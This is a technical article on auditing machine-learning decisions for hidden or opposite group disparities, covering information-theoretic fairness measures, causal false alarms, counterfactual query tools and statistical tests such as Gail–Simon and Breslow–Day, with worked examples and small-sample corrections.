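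Masking was less severe under plain federated averaging. The average gap within states was larger than the overall gap, but the overall gap was still 6.2 points, so an audit of the overall gap could have found the disparity. In these data, severe masking appeared only after someone had tried to make the model fair overall. That change lowered accuracy by little more than one point, and adding state limits lowered it by only another 0.2 points, so the federation could have avoided the masking with little further loss of accuracy.

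Other studies of the states also support checking each site, but they are weaker evidence of masking. *Bias Propagation in Federated Learning* warned that a model's bias over the combined data does not reflect its fairness at each participant. *Benefits of the Federation?* (Corbucci, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2025) describes a related result from that research. Sites that started with more bias tended to get fairer models from the federation, while sites that started with less often got more biased ones.

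Corbucci and colleagues found that some states had a larger income gap by sex and others a larger gap by marital status. They chose 20 of the 51 sites (the states and Puerto Rico) for their experiments and removed records to create or increase this contrast.

Heilmann, Corbucci and colleagues (2025), in *FeDa4Fair*, call the problem an "illusion of fairness", in which a shared model looks fair on average but discriminates at individual sites. They describe real federated datasets with conflicting biases as "exceedingly rare", and built a library to generate datasets with such biases. They kept their income data divided by state but dropped records until the largest gap at every site exceeded 9 points. They advise using the altered data only to test and develop methods.

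Their measure also cannot identify opposite gaps by itself, because it takes the largest difference between one group and everyone else, for either outcome, without recording whether the group gained or lost. Their experiments show that a repair can help on one attribute and fail on another. When they trained models to reduce disparity by sex, disparity by sex fell at every site, but at most sites disparity by race was higher than in the site's own model.

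Choosing a different model of similar quality can change which sites have a fairness problem. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) compared 50 models with nearly equal performance on American and Dutch census data. The models' disparities varied more at some sites than at others, so a federation that picks a model on overall figures alone could unknowingly make a choice that matters for some sites.

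Hospitals would be a natural place to look for masked disparity, but much of the medical research examines fairness between institutions instead. Half of the 38 studies reviewed in *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics* addressed it. *FairFedMed* (2025) distinguishes site fairness, or equal accuracy at every institution, from group fairness, which concerns patients' demographic groups. A model could be 90% accurate at every hospital and still make most of its errors on women at one and on men at another.

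## When conditioning gives a false alarm

Splitting the records by a second variable can make sex appear to matter when it did not influence any decision. This happened at the bank that used sex and income to assign customers to branches but not to decide on their loans. A biased test can have the same effect.

### A biased test and a fair decision

*Fairness Under Feature Exemptions* gives the example of a software firm with a biased coding test. Half of the applicants of each sex have the ability to do the job (U = 1) and half do not (U = 0). The test adds a point for men, so the score is

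W = Z + U

The firm does not rely on the test. It studies samples of each applicant's code, works out who has the ability, and hires those people, so Ŷ = U. With 1,000 applicants, the results are:

| Test score | Women | Women hired | Men | Men hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | – | 250 | 250 |
| All | 500 | 250 | 500 | 250 |

The firm hires half of each sex, and nobody's outcome would change if their sex changed. The total disparity is therefore 0. Among applicants who scored 1, however, the firm hires every woman and no man. Half of all applicants have that score, and their sex can be inferred with certainty from the decision, so the local disparity is 0.5 bits. Since the marginal disparity is 0, the whole 0.5 bits is synergy under every non-negative definition. The only bias in the process is a test that favours men, but an auditor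 could easily conclude that the firm secretly discriminates against them.

The false alarm arises because the score is a common effect of sex and ability, known in causal inference as a collider. Sex and ability are unrelated among applicants as a whole. But among those who scored 1, the men must lack ability, because their extra point accounts for the score, and the women must have ability. Grouping people by a common effect makes its causes dependent on each other within the groups. The decision follows ability, so within the groups it becomes dependent on sex too.

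A less biased test gives a smaller false alarm. Suppose the test gives the extra point to only one man in five. The applicants who score 1 are then 250 able women, 200 able men who got no extra point, and 50 men without ability who did. The firm hires all of the women and 80% of the men, a gap of 20 percentage points, and the local disparity is 0.054 bits. In this example the gap at a score of 1 always equals the share of men who get the extra point, so the auditor is actually measuring the bias of the test.

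### Disparities that a job can justify

An auditor usually conditions on a test score because the score might justify a disparity. *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions* takes this idea from the "business necessity" defence in American employment law, which can excuse an unequal outcome that is necessary for the business to operate normally. A fire department may need to test whether applicants can carry a person out of a burning building, even if more men than women pass. But in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the Supreme Court ruled against an employer whose aptitude tests were unrelated to the job.

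Features that meet this standard are critical, and the disparity they explain is exempt. The paper assumes that somebody has already decided which features are critical, and recommends that researchers work with lawyers and social scientists to make that decision. Other features can still be useful. If 60% of applicants pass a critical test and the firm can interview only 10%, it needs another way to choose among those who passed. The aim is to use the other features to improve that choice without adding disparity.

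Equalised odds, a popular fairness criterion, requires the decision to be independent of sex among people with the same true outcome, such as whether a past manager hired them. But if past managers relied on a biased aptitude test, a model that perfectly copies their choices satisfies equalised odds and repeats the bias.

*Fairness Under Feature Exemptions* asks for six properties in a measure of non-exempt disparity:

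1. It is zero if sex has no influence on the decision.
2. It is positive if the decision carries unique information about sex that the critical features lack.
3. It is positive for the XOR advertisement if sex enters the decision through a non-critical feature. It is zero if the critical features fully account for the link between sex and the decision, including any masking.
4. It equals the total disparity if no feature is critical.
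5. It never rises when another feature becomes critical.
6. It is zero if every feature is critical.

The last part of the third property needs a more exact statement. Divide the latent factors U into two groups, Uₐ and U_b. The measure must be zero if, for some division, (Z, Uₐ) and (Ŷ, U_b) are independent once the critical features W are known. Here Uₐ holds factors that already mask sex inside the critical features, while U_b holds factors that enter the decision separately. The paper's own measure is built on the same division:

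non-exempt disparity = min Uni((Z, Uₐ) : (Ŷ, U_b) | W), over all divisions of U

This measure is the smallest amount of unique information that the decision and U_b together carry about sex and Uₐ, beyond what W carries. It has all six properties, but other measures could too, because the properties mostly determine when a measure is zero, not how large it should otherwise be.

Together with the earlier split into visible and masked disparity, this gives four parts:

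| | Exempt | Non-exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | Red | Uni(Ŷ) |
| Masked | the rest of the total | non-exempt disparity − Uni(Ŷ) |

The applicant score Ŷ = Z + U₁ + U₂ from the earlier example has 0.311 bits of visible disparity and 0.689 bits of masked disparity. Both amounts are exempt if the extra point comes from a critical coding test, and neither is exempt if it comes from a non-critical aptitude test, even though the final scores are identical in the two cases.

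A simpler rule, which exempts any influence that reaches the decision only through a critical feature, would exempt too much. In the paper's counterexample, a firm subtracts a measure of ability from the biased coding score, which gives Ŷ = (Z + U) − U = Z, so it hires every man and no woman. Sex affects the decision only through the coding score, which is critical, so the simpler rule would exempt all of the disparity. But the score alone reveals the sex of only half of the applicants, and the firm uses ability, a second feature, to uncover the rest. The paper's measure therefore counts half of the 1 bit of disparity as non-exempt.

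### Two firms with identical records

The measure requires a causal model, and the paper proves that no observational measure can have all six properties. The proof uses two firms that record each applicant's sex Z and critical test score W, and apply the same rule, Ŷ = W ⊕ Z.

The first firm's test is biased because it reverses men's results, so W = Z ⊕ U. The firm's rule undoes the reversal, so Ŷ = U. The second firm's test is accurate, so W = U, and the rule gives Ŷ = Z ⊕ U. Sex and ability are independent and evenly split at both firms.

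| Sex Z | Score W | Decision Ŷ | Share of applicants | Ability at first firm | Ability at second firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1 |

The auditor sees only the first four columns, which are the same for both firms, so any observational measure must give both firms the same value. Sex has no influence on the first firm's decisions, so the first property requires that value to be zero. The second firm applies the XOR rule, so the third property requires it to be positive. No number can be both, which proves the theorem. A larger sample would not help, because the distributions are identical.

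Dropping the first property would not solve the problem. If the test is not critical at either firm, the third property alone requires zero for the first firm and a positive value for the second. Dutta and colleagues had proved a similar theorem for their shorter list of four properties.

One objection is that the first firm's case is very unlikely, since it requires two influences of sex to cancel exactly. Researchers often rule out such coincidences by assuming "faithfulness", meaning that variables are independent only when the causal structure makes them so. Dutta and colleagues suggest that local disparity is usable when influences do not cancel and the causal model meets such an assumption.

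Assuming faithfulness does not remove the false alarm, however. The firm that hires on code samples never uses sex or the biased score, so its decisions involve no cancelling effects for the assumption to rule out. Another problem is that faithfulness rules out the perfect masking that the auditor is looking for. In the balanced XOR advertisement, sex affects every decision, but its effects cancel exactly, so sex is independent of the decisions overall.

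### What each measure misses

*Fairness Under Feature Exemptions* compares three observational measures that have some of the six properties. The first is the unique information in the decision, relative to the critical features. The second is the local disparity with the critical features as W. The third is I(Z;Ŷ|W,X′), which also conditions on a non-critical feature X′ that the auditor suspects is a mask. The table gives the values of these measures and the paper's causal measure, in bits, for five rules.

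| Rule | Causal measure | Unique | Local | Local with X′ | X′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hires on ability; biased score is critical | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | code samples |
| XOR advertisement; skill is critical | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | none needed |
| XOR advertisement; skill is not critical | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | skill |
| Score Z + U₁ + U₂; U₁ is critical, aptitude test is biased | 1 | 0.311 | 0.5 | 0 | aptitude test |
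| XOR advertisement; sex and skill in one postcode | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | postcode |

Unique information never gives a false alarm when sex has no influence, and the paper proves this in general. Dutta and Hamman prefer it partly for that reason. A positive value is good evidence of non-exempt disparity. However, unique information misses everything masked, so a value of zero is only weak evidence that non-exempt disparity is absent.

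Local disparity detects a mask that comes from the critical features, but it also raises the false alarm in the first row. Adding X′ can correct both kinds of error if the auditor chooses X′ well. The aptitude score in the fourth row is a bad choice because it contains the bias, so conditioning on it hides the disparity the auditor was trying to find.

The last row is the earlier postcode example, where the first digit encodes sex and the second encodes skill. A stricter criterion called justifiable fairness requires the local disparity to be zero for every set of features that includes the critical ones. The postcode rule satisfies even this criterion, because the postcode counts as a single feature.

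An auditor who does not know what the digits mean might try every way of dividing the postcodes into two groups. Four postcodes can be divided in only seven ways, but 100 can be divided in about 6 × 10²⁹. The auditor also cannot use this search to tell a fair rule from an unfair one. For the XOR rule, one of the seven divisions gives a local disparity of 1 bit, four give 0.189 bits and two give 0. A fair rule that uses only the second digit gives the same set of seven values. For the fair rule, the division that gives 1 bit puts postcodes 00 and 11 in one group and 01 and 10 in the other, which makes it a common effect of sex and skill.

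### Penalties tested on simulated and real data

The choice of measure also matters in training, because developers can add a fairness measure to a model's loss as a penalty. Dutta and colleagues tried this with a simulated advertisement for an editorial job. The sensitive attribute was whether a person was a native English speaker. It raised people's scores for writing and for browsing history, but not for living nearby. The past decisions that the model learned from gave all three scores equal weight, and only writing was critical. With the stronger of the two penalty settings, the average weights relative to the model's threshold were:

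| Penalty | Writing | Browsing | Living nearby | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 98.5% |
| Marginal disparity | 1.01 | 1.03 | 13.9 | 70.2% |
| Local disparity | 2.05 | 0.02 | 2.57 | 80.8% |

The marginal penalty made the model choose people mainly by where they lived, which equalised the groups but ignored who could write. The local penalty almost eliminated the model's use of browsing history and gave more weight to writing, as intended. Some loss of accuracy was unavoidable because the researchers measured accuracy against past decisions that had used browsing history.

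*Fairness Under Feature Exemptions* extended the experiment to neural networks and four simulated job ads, including the newspaper editor ad described earlier. The researchers checked whether each penalty reduced the true non-exempt disparity.

| Simulated advertisement | Marginal | Equalised odds | Unique | Local | Local with X′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporter; all four kinds of disparity | reduced it at high cost | little effect | reduced it | reduced it | reduced it |
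| Newspaper editor; masked by a critical feature | missed it | missed it | missed it | reduced it | reduced it |
| Website manager; masked by a non-critical feature | missed it | missed it | missed it | missed it | reduced it |
| Editor; fair past decisions, biased writing score | little effect | little effect | little effect | false alarm | false alarm |

The last row repeats the biased coding test in a trained network. There was almost no disparity to remove, but the two local penalties responded as if there were. They made the networks much less accurate and slightly increased the true non-exempt disparity. A false alarm can therefore do harm if a developer acts on it.

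The third measure's success with the website manager is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers knew, or at least suspected, which feature was masking the disparity and so chose it as X′. In the last row, their choice of X′ did not prevent the false alarm.

They also trained networks on two real datasets, with sex as the sensitive attribute in both. For the Adult census data they treated weekly working hours as critical. For German Credit, a set of 1,000 bank customers, they used the number of existing credits at the bank. The accuracies were:

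| Penalty | Adult | German Credit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.14% | 75.9% |
| Marginal disparity | 83.66% | 74.0% |
| Local disparity | 84.33% | 75.3% |
| Unique information | 84.93% | 74.3% |
| Equalised odds | 84.86% | 75.5% |

The marginal penalty reduced accuracy the most on both datasets. The unique-information penalty reduced it the least on Adult and the second most on German Credit, but a difference of one percentage point on German Credit represents at most ten people.

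On Adult, the marginal penalty lowered the marginal disparity below the local disparity. This resembles the American states in the previous section, where reducing the overall gap left larger local gaps. But working hours may well be a common effect of sex and other factors that influence income, so conditioning on hours could create some of the local disparity. According to the paper, synergy in these results could be either masked disparity or a false alarm, and telling which might require some knowledge of the causes.

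### Changing the attribute and asking again

Instead of relying on past records, an auditor who can query the model can submit an applicant's profile twice, changing only the sex. If the decision changes, the model uses sex directly. This test would catch the XOR advertisement at once, without the auditor having to guess which variable is the mask.

But the test answers a narrower question than whether sex influenced the decision. The four hiring rules below show the difference.

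| Rule | Does changing only the sex field change the decision? | Does sex influence the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| XOR rule with an accurate test | Always | Yes |
| XOR rule with a test that reverses men's ability | Always | No |
| Hires on the score from a test that favours men | Never | Yes |
| Hires on code samples | Never | No |

The first two rules belong to the two firms in the impossibility proof. The firms have identical records and identical programs, so an auditor cannot tell them apart by querying the programs or even by reading all of the source code. The firms differ in the test, which happens before the program runs.

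In the third rule, the program never sees the applicant's sex. A man would have had a lower score if he had been a woman, but the auditor's altered profile keeps his original score. To get the right answer, the auditor would also have to change the score by the right amount, which requires a causal model of the test. Sometimes the auditor can get this model from separate evidence. For example, if the bias comes from the people who mark the test, the auditor could have a sample marked again without names.

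The Adult networks in *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions* are a real example of this limitation. Sex was not one of their inputs, so changing it could not alter any prediction. The network trained without a penalty still had clear marginal and local disparities.

Recent tools automate these queries. *FairLint-DL* (Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari, 2026) presents a code editor extension that trains a small neural network on a dataset, then varies the protected attributes while holding the other features fixed. On Adult, 96.0% of the 500 people tested exceeded the tool's discrimination threshold of 0.1 bits, and the average was 0.619 bits. On German Credit, all 200 people did, and the average was 0.935 bits. Yet the average disparate impact ratio on German Credit was 0.94, well above the four-fifths threshold.

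Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari present German Credit as a case where individual and group fairness disagree, which sounds like masking. Their formulas suggest a simpler explanation. The tool averages a person's predicted probabilities over all the altered profiles and then takes the entropy of that average:

score = h(average predicted probability)

The entropy of a model's decision is high whenever the model is unsure, even if the protected attributes make no difference. A model that gave everyone a 65% chance of being a good customer, whatever their age or sex, would have an entropy of 0.934 bits. The total disparity is also an entropy, but only because sex and the latent factors together determine the decision. When a model outputs probabilities, the auditor has to subtract the uncertainty that remains after the attributes are known.

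The paper defines the ratio for each person as the lowest predicted probability divided by the highest when the protected attributes vary. The 0.94 is the average over people, so it is not a group comparison either. On German Credit, changing age and sex therefore had little effect on most predictions, and only 3.5% of people had a ratio that failed the four-fifths rule. On Adult, the average ratio was 0.58 and 69.8% of people had a ratio that failed, which is much better evidence that the model used the protected attributes directly. However, age was one of the attributes varied, and it was also one of the strongest predictors of income.

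Queries can miss a disparity between groups, as the results for race on Adult show. Race had almost no direct importance in the network's predictions (0.010, compared with 0.891 for education), but the ratio between racial groups' rates of favourable predictions was only 0.564. Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari attribute the difference to features correlated with race. They caution that the tool audits its own network, which may behave differently from the model a developer eventually uses.

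A conditioning tool reached a different result on the same dataset. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes Condor, which tests whether a protected attribute is related to a ranking beyond what task-relevant features explain. Across five datasets it found no influence for most attributes, but on Adult it reported that race had a direct influence. The two tools audited different models, so both results could be correct. But Condor's could also be a false alarm if race affects one of the features it conditions on, and the impossibility theorem means that the ranking data alone cannot rule this out.

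Another approach is to measure the effect of proxies for the protected attribute, as *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) did for individual decisions on the Adult dataset. On average, the proxies raised men's scores by 7.49 points and lowered women's by 7.95. These averages match the overall gap between the sexes, which the paper treats as confirmation that the individual measurements are sound.

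That check would also approve a perfectly masked rule. In the balanced XOR advertisement, being male helps skilled men and hurts unskilled men, so the average effect among men is zero, and the same is true among women. Both averages match the overall gap of zero, even though changing any person's sex would reverse their outcome. An auditor who has measured the effect on each decision should therefore also report the average absolute effect, in which positive and negative effects cannot cancel.

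## Detecting opposite gaps in finite data

Splitting the records by a second variable does not help if the auditor then averages the signed gaps, as some standard fairness statistics do. Other tests keep opposite gaps separate, but they must allow for chance, which produces gaps in any sample even when the decisions are fair.

### Conditional statistics that cancel

Statisticians call each level of W a stratum. Suppose a lender has two branches, and 100 men and 100 women apply at each. The first branch approves 70 of the men and 30 of the women. The second approves 30 of the men and 70 of the women.

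Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, proposed conditional demographic disparity (CDD) as a minimum standard of statistical evidence for European discrimination cases. Within a stratum, the disparity for women is

DD = women's share of the rejected − women's share of the approved

This is 70% − 30% = +40 points at the first branch and 30% − 70% = −40 points at the second. The summary figure is the average over strata, weighted by size:

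CDD = ½ × (+40) + ½ × (−40) = 0

The underlying definition avoids this problem because a disparity in any one stratum violates it. But Wachter and colleagues warn that an auditor who searches every combination of attributes will find violations by chance, even in an unbiased system. They recommend testing a group separately only if there was already good reason to suspect bias against it. Otherwise they recommend averaging, which protects against false alarms but also hides opposite gaps.

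Amazon built the averaged version into SageMaker Clarify, its service for checking machine learning models. In *Conditional Demographic Disparity (CDD)*, AWS presents it as a way to rule out Simpson's paradox. Amazon closed Clarify to new customers on July 30, 2026, but in *Clarify availability change*, AWS tells users to compute the same bias metrics with their own code, so the formula will probably remain in use after the service ends.

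AIF360, an open-source fairness toolkit, has a function with the same name that averages over the protected groups instead of over strata. With two groups, one group's disparity is always the negative of the other's. If the groups are the same size, the disparities cancel and the result is zero for any set of decisions, even if the lender approves every man and no woman.

The Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio, which dates from 1959 and is common in medical research, also pools the strata. Let a and b be the numbers of men approved and rejected in a stratum, c and d the same numbers for women, and n the total. Then

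OR = Σ (ad/n) ÷ Σ (bc/n)

For the two branches, the formula gives (4,900 + 900) ÷ (900 + 4,900) = 1, the value for no disparity. The formula is designed to estimate a single odds ratio that all strata share, but the branches have different odds ratios, 5.44 and 0.18.

Both statistics correct for an uneven distribution of men and women across strata, but not for gaps that point in opposite directions. They therefore detect the masking at the earlier two-branch bank, where women did worse by 20 points at each branch but the overall rates were equal. The CDD there is +16 points and the pooled odds ratio is 2.67.

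### Testing whether the gaps differ

The interaction term in a regression estimates the difference between the gaps, so opposite gaps add up instead of cancelling. For the lender, the difference is 80 points with a standard error of 9.2 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

The Breslow–Day test does the same job for odds ratios. For each stratum, the auditor works out how many men the lender would have approved if the stratum had the pooled odds ratio but kept its own totals. With an odds ratio of 1, that is 50 men at each branch. The variance of this count is 1 ÷ (1/50 + 1/50 + 1/50 + 1/50) = 12.5, and the test statistic is

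(70 − 50)² ÷ 12.5 + (30 − 50)² ÷ 12.5 = 64

If the true odds ratios were equal, the statistic would follow a chi-square distribution with one fewer degree of freedom than there are strata. With two strata, it would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time.

A significant result shows that the gaps differ, but they may still be in the same direction. A lender that favours men by 40 percentage points at one branch and by 5 at another would give a significant result in a large enough sample. Whether the gaps differ can also depend on the scale used to measure them. If a lender approves 95% of men and 75% of women at one branch, and 60% and 40% at the other, the gap is 20 points at both, but the odds ratios are 6.3 and 2.25. The direction of a gap, however, is the same on both scales.

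### Testing for opposite signs

Medical researchers face the same question when a treatment may help some patients and harm others. They call this a qualitative interaction, and Gail and Simon published the standard test for it in 1985. To apply the test, the auditor divides each stratum's gap by its standard error and squares the result, then adds up the squares separately for the strata that favour men and the strata that favour women. The test statistic Q is the smaller of the two sums, so it is large only if there is strong evidence in both directions.

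At each of the lender's branches, the standard error is

√(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 100 + 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 100) = 0.0648

The gaps are +0.40 and −0.40, each 6.17 standard errors from zero. The square of 6.17 is 38.1, which is also the value of both sums and of Q.

The critical value comes from the case in which a false alarm is most likely. One stratum strongly favours men and the others have no true gap. Each of those others has an even chance of appearing to favour women. With k strata, the number that do so behaves like the number of heads in k − 1 coin tosses, which leads to the formula in SAS's *Gail-Simon Test for Qualitative Interactions*:

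p = Σ P(h heads in k − 1 tosses) × P(χ²ₕ > Q), for h from 1 to k − 1

Here χ²ₕ is a chi-square variable with h degrees of freedom. With two strata, the formula reduces to half the upper-tail probability of χ²₁, which is 5% when Q is 2.71. The lender's Q of 38.1 is far above 2.71.

The table compares the statistics for the lender, the earlier two-branch bank and the six Berkeley departments. The 5% critical values are in brackets.

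| Statistic | Bank: both branches favour men | Lender: branches reversed | Berkeley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall gap, men minus women (points) | 0 | 0 | +14 |
| CDD for women (points) | +16 | 0 | −2 |
| Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio | 2.67 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Breslow–Day | 0 (3.84) | 64 (3.84) | 18.8 (11.07) |
| Gail–Simon | 0 (2.71) | 38.1 (2.71) | 1.7 (7.48) |

The Berkeley data show why an auditor needs both tests. The Breslow–Day result is significant because of the large gap in favour of women in department A, but the gaps in favour of men are well within what chance could produce, so the data give no good evidence of opposite gaps.

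Miller, Molinari and Stoye (2024), in *Testing Sign Congruence Between Two Parameters*, recommend a simpler form of the same test for two strata. The auditor reports opposite signs if the estimated gaps have opposite signs and each is more than 1.64 standard errors from zero. Some earlier tests required 1.96 to allow for testing two gaps at once, but Miller and colleagues prove that this is unnecessarily strict.

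The test is still conservative when both gaps are small. If both true gaps are zero, it gives a false alarm only 0.5% of the time instead of the permitted 5%, and for the same reason it is unlikely to detect small opposite gaps. For an 80% chance of detecting gaps of +40 and −40 points, an auditor needs about 22 people per group in each stratum, compared with about 1,700 for gaps of +5 and −5 points around an approval rate of 50%. Miller and colleagues found that a test could avoid this weakness only by sometimes reporting opposite signs when an estimate is almost exactly zero, and they advise against using such a test.

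*Detecting Qualitative Interaction* (Bayman, Chaloner and Cowles, 2014) describes a clinical trial with ambiguous results, which tested whether cooling patients during brain aneurysm surgery improved their recovery. Good outcomes rose from 57% to 69% among men and fell from 66% to 64% among women. The difference in effect between the sexes was significant (p = 0.03), but the Gail–Simon test for opposite effects was not (p > 0.2). Bayman and colleagues instead calculated the probability that the true effects had opposite signs, which rose from 16% before the data to 64% after. When they counted only effects of at least 10 points in each direction, the probability was almost zero. An auditor could likewise decide beforehand how large a gap has to be to matter.

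Newer methods can be more sensitive and can identify the strata responsible. Gail and Simon's test gave p = 0.088 on data they had analysed themselves. *Simultaneous directional inference* (2023) applied a more recent test to the same data and got p = 0.040. Its procedure then tests the individual strata to establish which effects are positive and which are negative, without raising the overall error rate.

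None of these tests can show that a system has no opposite gaps, because a non-significant result may only mean that the sample was too small. *Testing for subgroup treatment effect consistency in the Cox model* (2026) points out that the usual test starts by assuming exactly equal effects across subgroups, which are very unlikely. In its test, the analyst instead assumes that the effects differ by at least a chosen margin, and concludes that they are consistent only if the data contradict this. A lender that wants to show its branches treat men and women alike should have to meet that standard.

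The calculations are easy to run. SAS includes the Gail–Simon test in its standard procedure for tables, and Yu, Suh and Pan have published an R package for it. Held's R function in *gailSimon* needs only the gaps and their standard errors, so an auditor can apply it to published figures without access to individual records.

### Crossing questions in educational testing

Test designers have studied a similar pattern for decades. A question shows differential item functioning if equally able people from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly. The difference is uniform if the same group has the advantage at every ability level, and crossing if one group has the advantage at low ability and the other at high ability.

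Suppose that ability is measured in standard deviations from the average, and that two groups have these chances of answering a question correctly:

| Ability | Group A | Group B | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 18% | 38% | −20 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| +1 | 82% | 62% | +20 |

Suppose a test question separates strong from weak students better in group A than in group B. If both groups have the same symmetrical spread of abilities, the average gap is zero and the Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio is 1. Testing organisations have long used this ratio to screen questions. It detects uniform differences well but can entirely miss crossing ones, where the favoured group changes with ability.

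In 1990 Swaminathan and Rogers proposed logistic regression as a remedy. With θ for ability and Z for group, the model is

log odds of a correct answer = b₀ + b₁θ + b₂Z + b₃θZ

The coefficient b₂ measures a uniform difference between the groups, and b₃ measures how the difference changes with ability. The lines for the two groups cross at θ = −b₂/b₃. If few people have abilities near or beyond that point, one group has the advantage over almost the whole range, and the lines do not cross in any practical sense. If Z is 1 for group A, the table has b₂ = 0 and b₃ = 1, so the lines cross at average ability, where a crossing matters most.

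Another method, crossing SIBTEST, estimates the crossing point and reverses the sign of the gaps on one side of it before adding them up. The gaps in the table would then add together instead of canceling. The significance test has to account for the crossing point having been fitted to the same data.

An auditor can use the same regression when W is a score rather than a set of branches. The regression is more sensitive than comparing many separate strata because it estimates one trend instead of a gap for every score. However, it can miss the gaps if their direction changes twice. If a lender favours men with middling scores and women with low or high ones, a straight-line trend may be flat. Adding a squared term, θ²Z, would reveal that pattern.

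### Why small samples look masked

Local disparity in bits avoids cancellation, but estimates of it are too high because chance gaps can only add to the total. The simple "plug-in" estimate puts the observed proportions directly into the formula.

The size of the error follows from the behaviour of a single stratum. Suppose the decision is independent of sex there, and let z be the observed gap divided by its standard error. For small gaps, the estimated information in a stratum of n people is approximately

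z² ÷ 2n natural units, or z² ÷ (2n ln 2) bits

With no true gap, z² has an average of 1. The stratum's estimate is therefore too high by 1/(2n ln 2) bits on average. The local disparity weights each stratum by its share of the N people in the data, n/N, which turns this into 1/(2N ln 2). Adding up k strata gives

average error ≈ k ÷ (2N ln 2) bits

An auditor with 1,000 decisions in 50 strata should thus expect a local disparity of

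50 ÷ (2 × 1,000 × 0.693) = 0.036 bits

when there is no disparity at all. With 10 men and 10 women per stratum and an approval rate of 50%, this corresponds to a chance gap of about 22 points. Averaging the absolute gaps has the same fault, and would give about 18 points.

The marginal disparity has only one stratum, so its average error is 0.0007 bits. The local figure is about 50 times as large, which looks like masking. Every non-negative definition of synergy would give at least 0.035 bits on average for this fair rule, because the synergy cannot be smaller than the local disparity minus the marginal disparity.

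Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions*, found the same tendency more generally. If the target has S values, each source has R values, and the sample size is N, the error in the synergy scales as S × R²/N, while the error in the redundancy scales only as S × R/N. In simulations where the true redundancy was larger than the synergy, small samples made the synergy appear larger.

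This error hardly affects Hamman and Dutta's experiments, which divided tens of thousands of records among at most ten sites. It would greatly affect an audit of a few thousand job applications across hundreds of employers. In such an audit, researchers can instead estimate how much the employers' gaps vary beyond chance.

### Permutation tests and corrections

A permutation test shows how large a figure chance would produce. The auditor shuffles the labels "man" and "woman" among the people within each stratum, then recalculates the local disparity. The shuffling breaks any link between sex and the decision while preserving the number of men, women and approvals in each stratum. After 999 shuffles, the p-value is

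p = (1 + number of shuffled figures at least as large as the real one) ÷ 1,000

In the example with 50 strata, the shuffled figures would average about 0.036 bits, and about 5% of them would exceed 0.049. An observed value of 0.060 bits would therefore be significant, but 0.040 would not. Shuffling across the whole dataset would be a mistake, because it would also break the link between sex and W.

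The test detects any local disparity, including one that favours men everywhere. To test for masking specifically, the auditor needs a comparison in which sex matters equally in every stratum. The auditor can, for example, fit a regression without an interaction term, use it to generate artificial decisions for the same people, and see how often these produce as large a difference between the local and marginal disparities as the real decisions do.

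A significance test does not correct the estimate. The most direct correction is to calculate the expected error and subtract it, a method Panzeri and Treves (1996) developed for recordings of nerve cells. With an expected error of 0.036 bits, an observed 0.060 bits would become 0.024 bits.

A second method, quadratic extrapolation, estimates the error from the data. *Interpreting higher-order dependence in multimorbidity using cohort data* applies it to records of patients with several illnesses. It assumes that the estimate from N people has the form

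estimate = true value + a₁/N + a₂/N²

The analyst calculates the estimate from all the data, a random half and a random quarter, then solves for the true value:

true value ≈ (8 × full − 6 × half + quarter) ÷ 3

For the fair rule with 50 strata, the error formula predicts 0.036, 0.072 and 0.144 bits, and the corrected value is exactly 0. In practice the correction would be less reliable, because the quarter sample has only five people per stratum, too few for the formula to hold well. Corrected values can also be slightly negative, which means there is no evidence of disparity.

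For sparser data, *Estimating the Mutual Information between two Discrete, Asymmetric Variables with Limited Samples* (2019) offers a Bayesian estimator. It is designed for a variable with few values paired with one that has so many that most appear rarely. Local disparity can be put in this form with the chain rule:

I(Z;Ŷ|W) = I(Z;(Ŷ,W)) − I(Z;W)

Sex has two values in both terms, while the other variable may have hundreds. The method still needs some of that variable's values to repeat, because a person alone in a stratum cannot be compared with anyone.

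### Scores, bins and continuous data

If W is a test score or an income, the simplest approach is to divide it into bins, but the choice of bins affects the result. Suppose a lender approves 70% of women and 30% of men in the lower half of scores, and the reverse in the upper half. The true local disparity is 0.119 bits. The table shows what an auditor with 1,000 decisions would find on average.

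| Bins | True disparity between the sexes within bins (bits) | Average plug-in estimate (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| One bin | 0 | 0.001 |
| Two bins, cut at the 25th percentile | 0.039 | 0.041 |
| Two bins, cut at the median | 0.119 | 0.120 |
| Fifty equal bins | 0.119 | 0.155 |

Bins that are too wide hide the reversal, but narrowing them too much adds error. Trying many cut points and keeping the most striking result creates false alarms, so the auditor should fix the bins beforehand or run the same search on every shuffled dataset.

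Binning also suits most PID software. *Partial information decomposition for mixed discrete and continuous* (2024) notes that most definitions apply only to variables with a limited number of values. Definitions that allow continuous data often assume a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution.

Under that assumption, Bertschinger and colleagues' definition has recently become much faster to compute. Sheelo, Golan and Pakman (2026), in *Gaussian BROJA Partial Information Decomposition in Closed Form*, derived an exact formula that replaces the numerical search. Suppose an auditor wants to know what a credit score and an income reveal about a customer's age. The unique information in the credit score is then

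Uni = ½ log₂ (variance of age left once income is known ÷ variance of age left once the score is known)

or zero if this is negative. If the two variances are 200 and 100, the score has half a bit of unique information and income has none. For a target with several dimensions, the formula makes this comparison along several directions and adds up the results.

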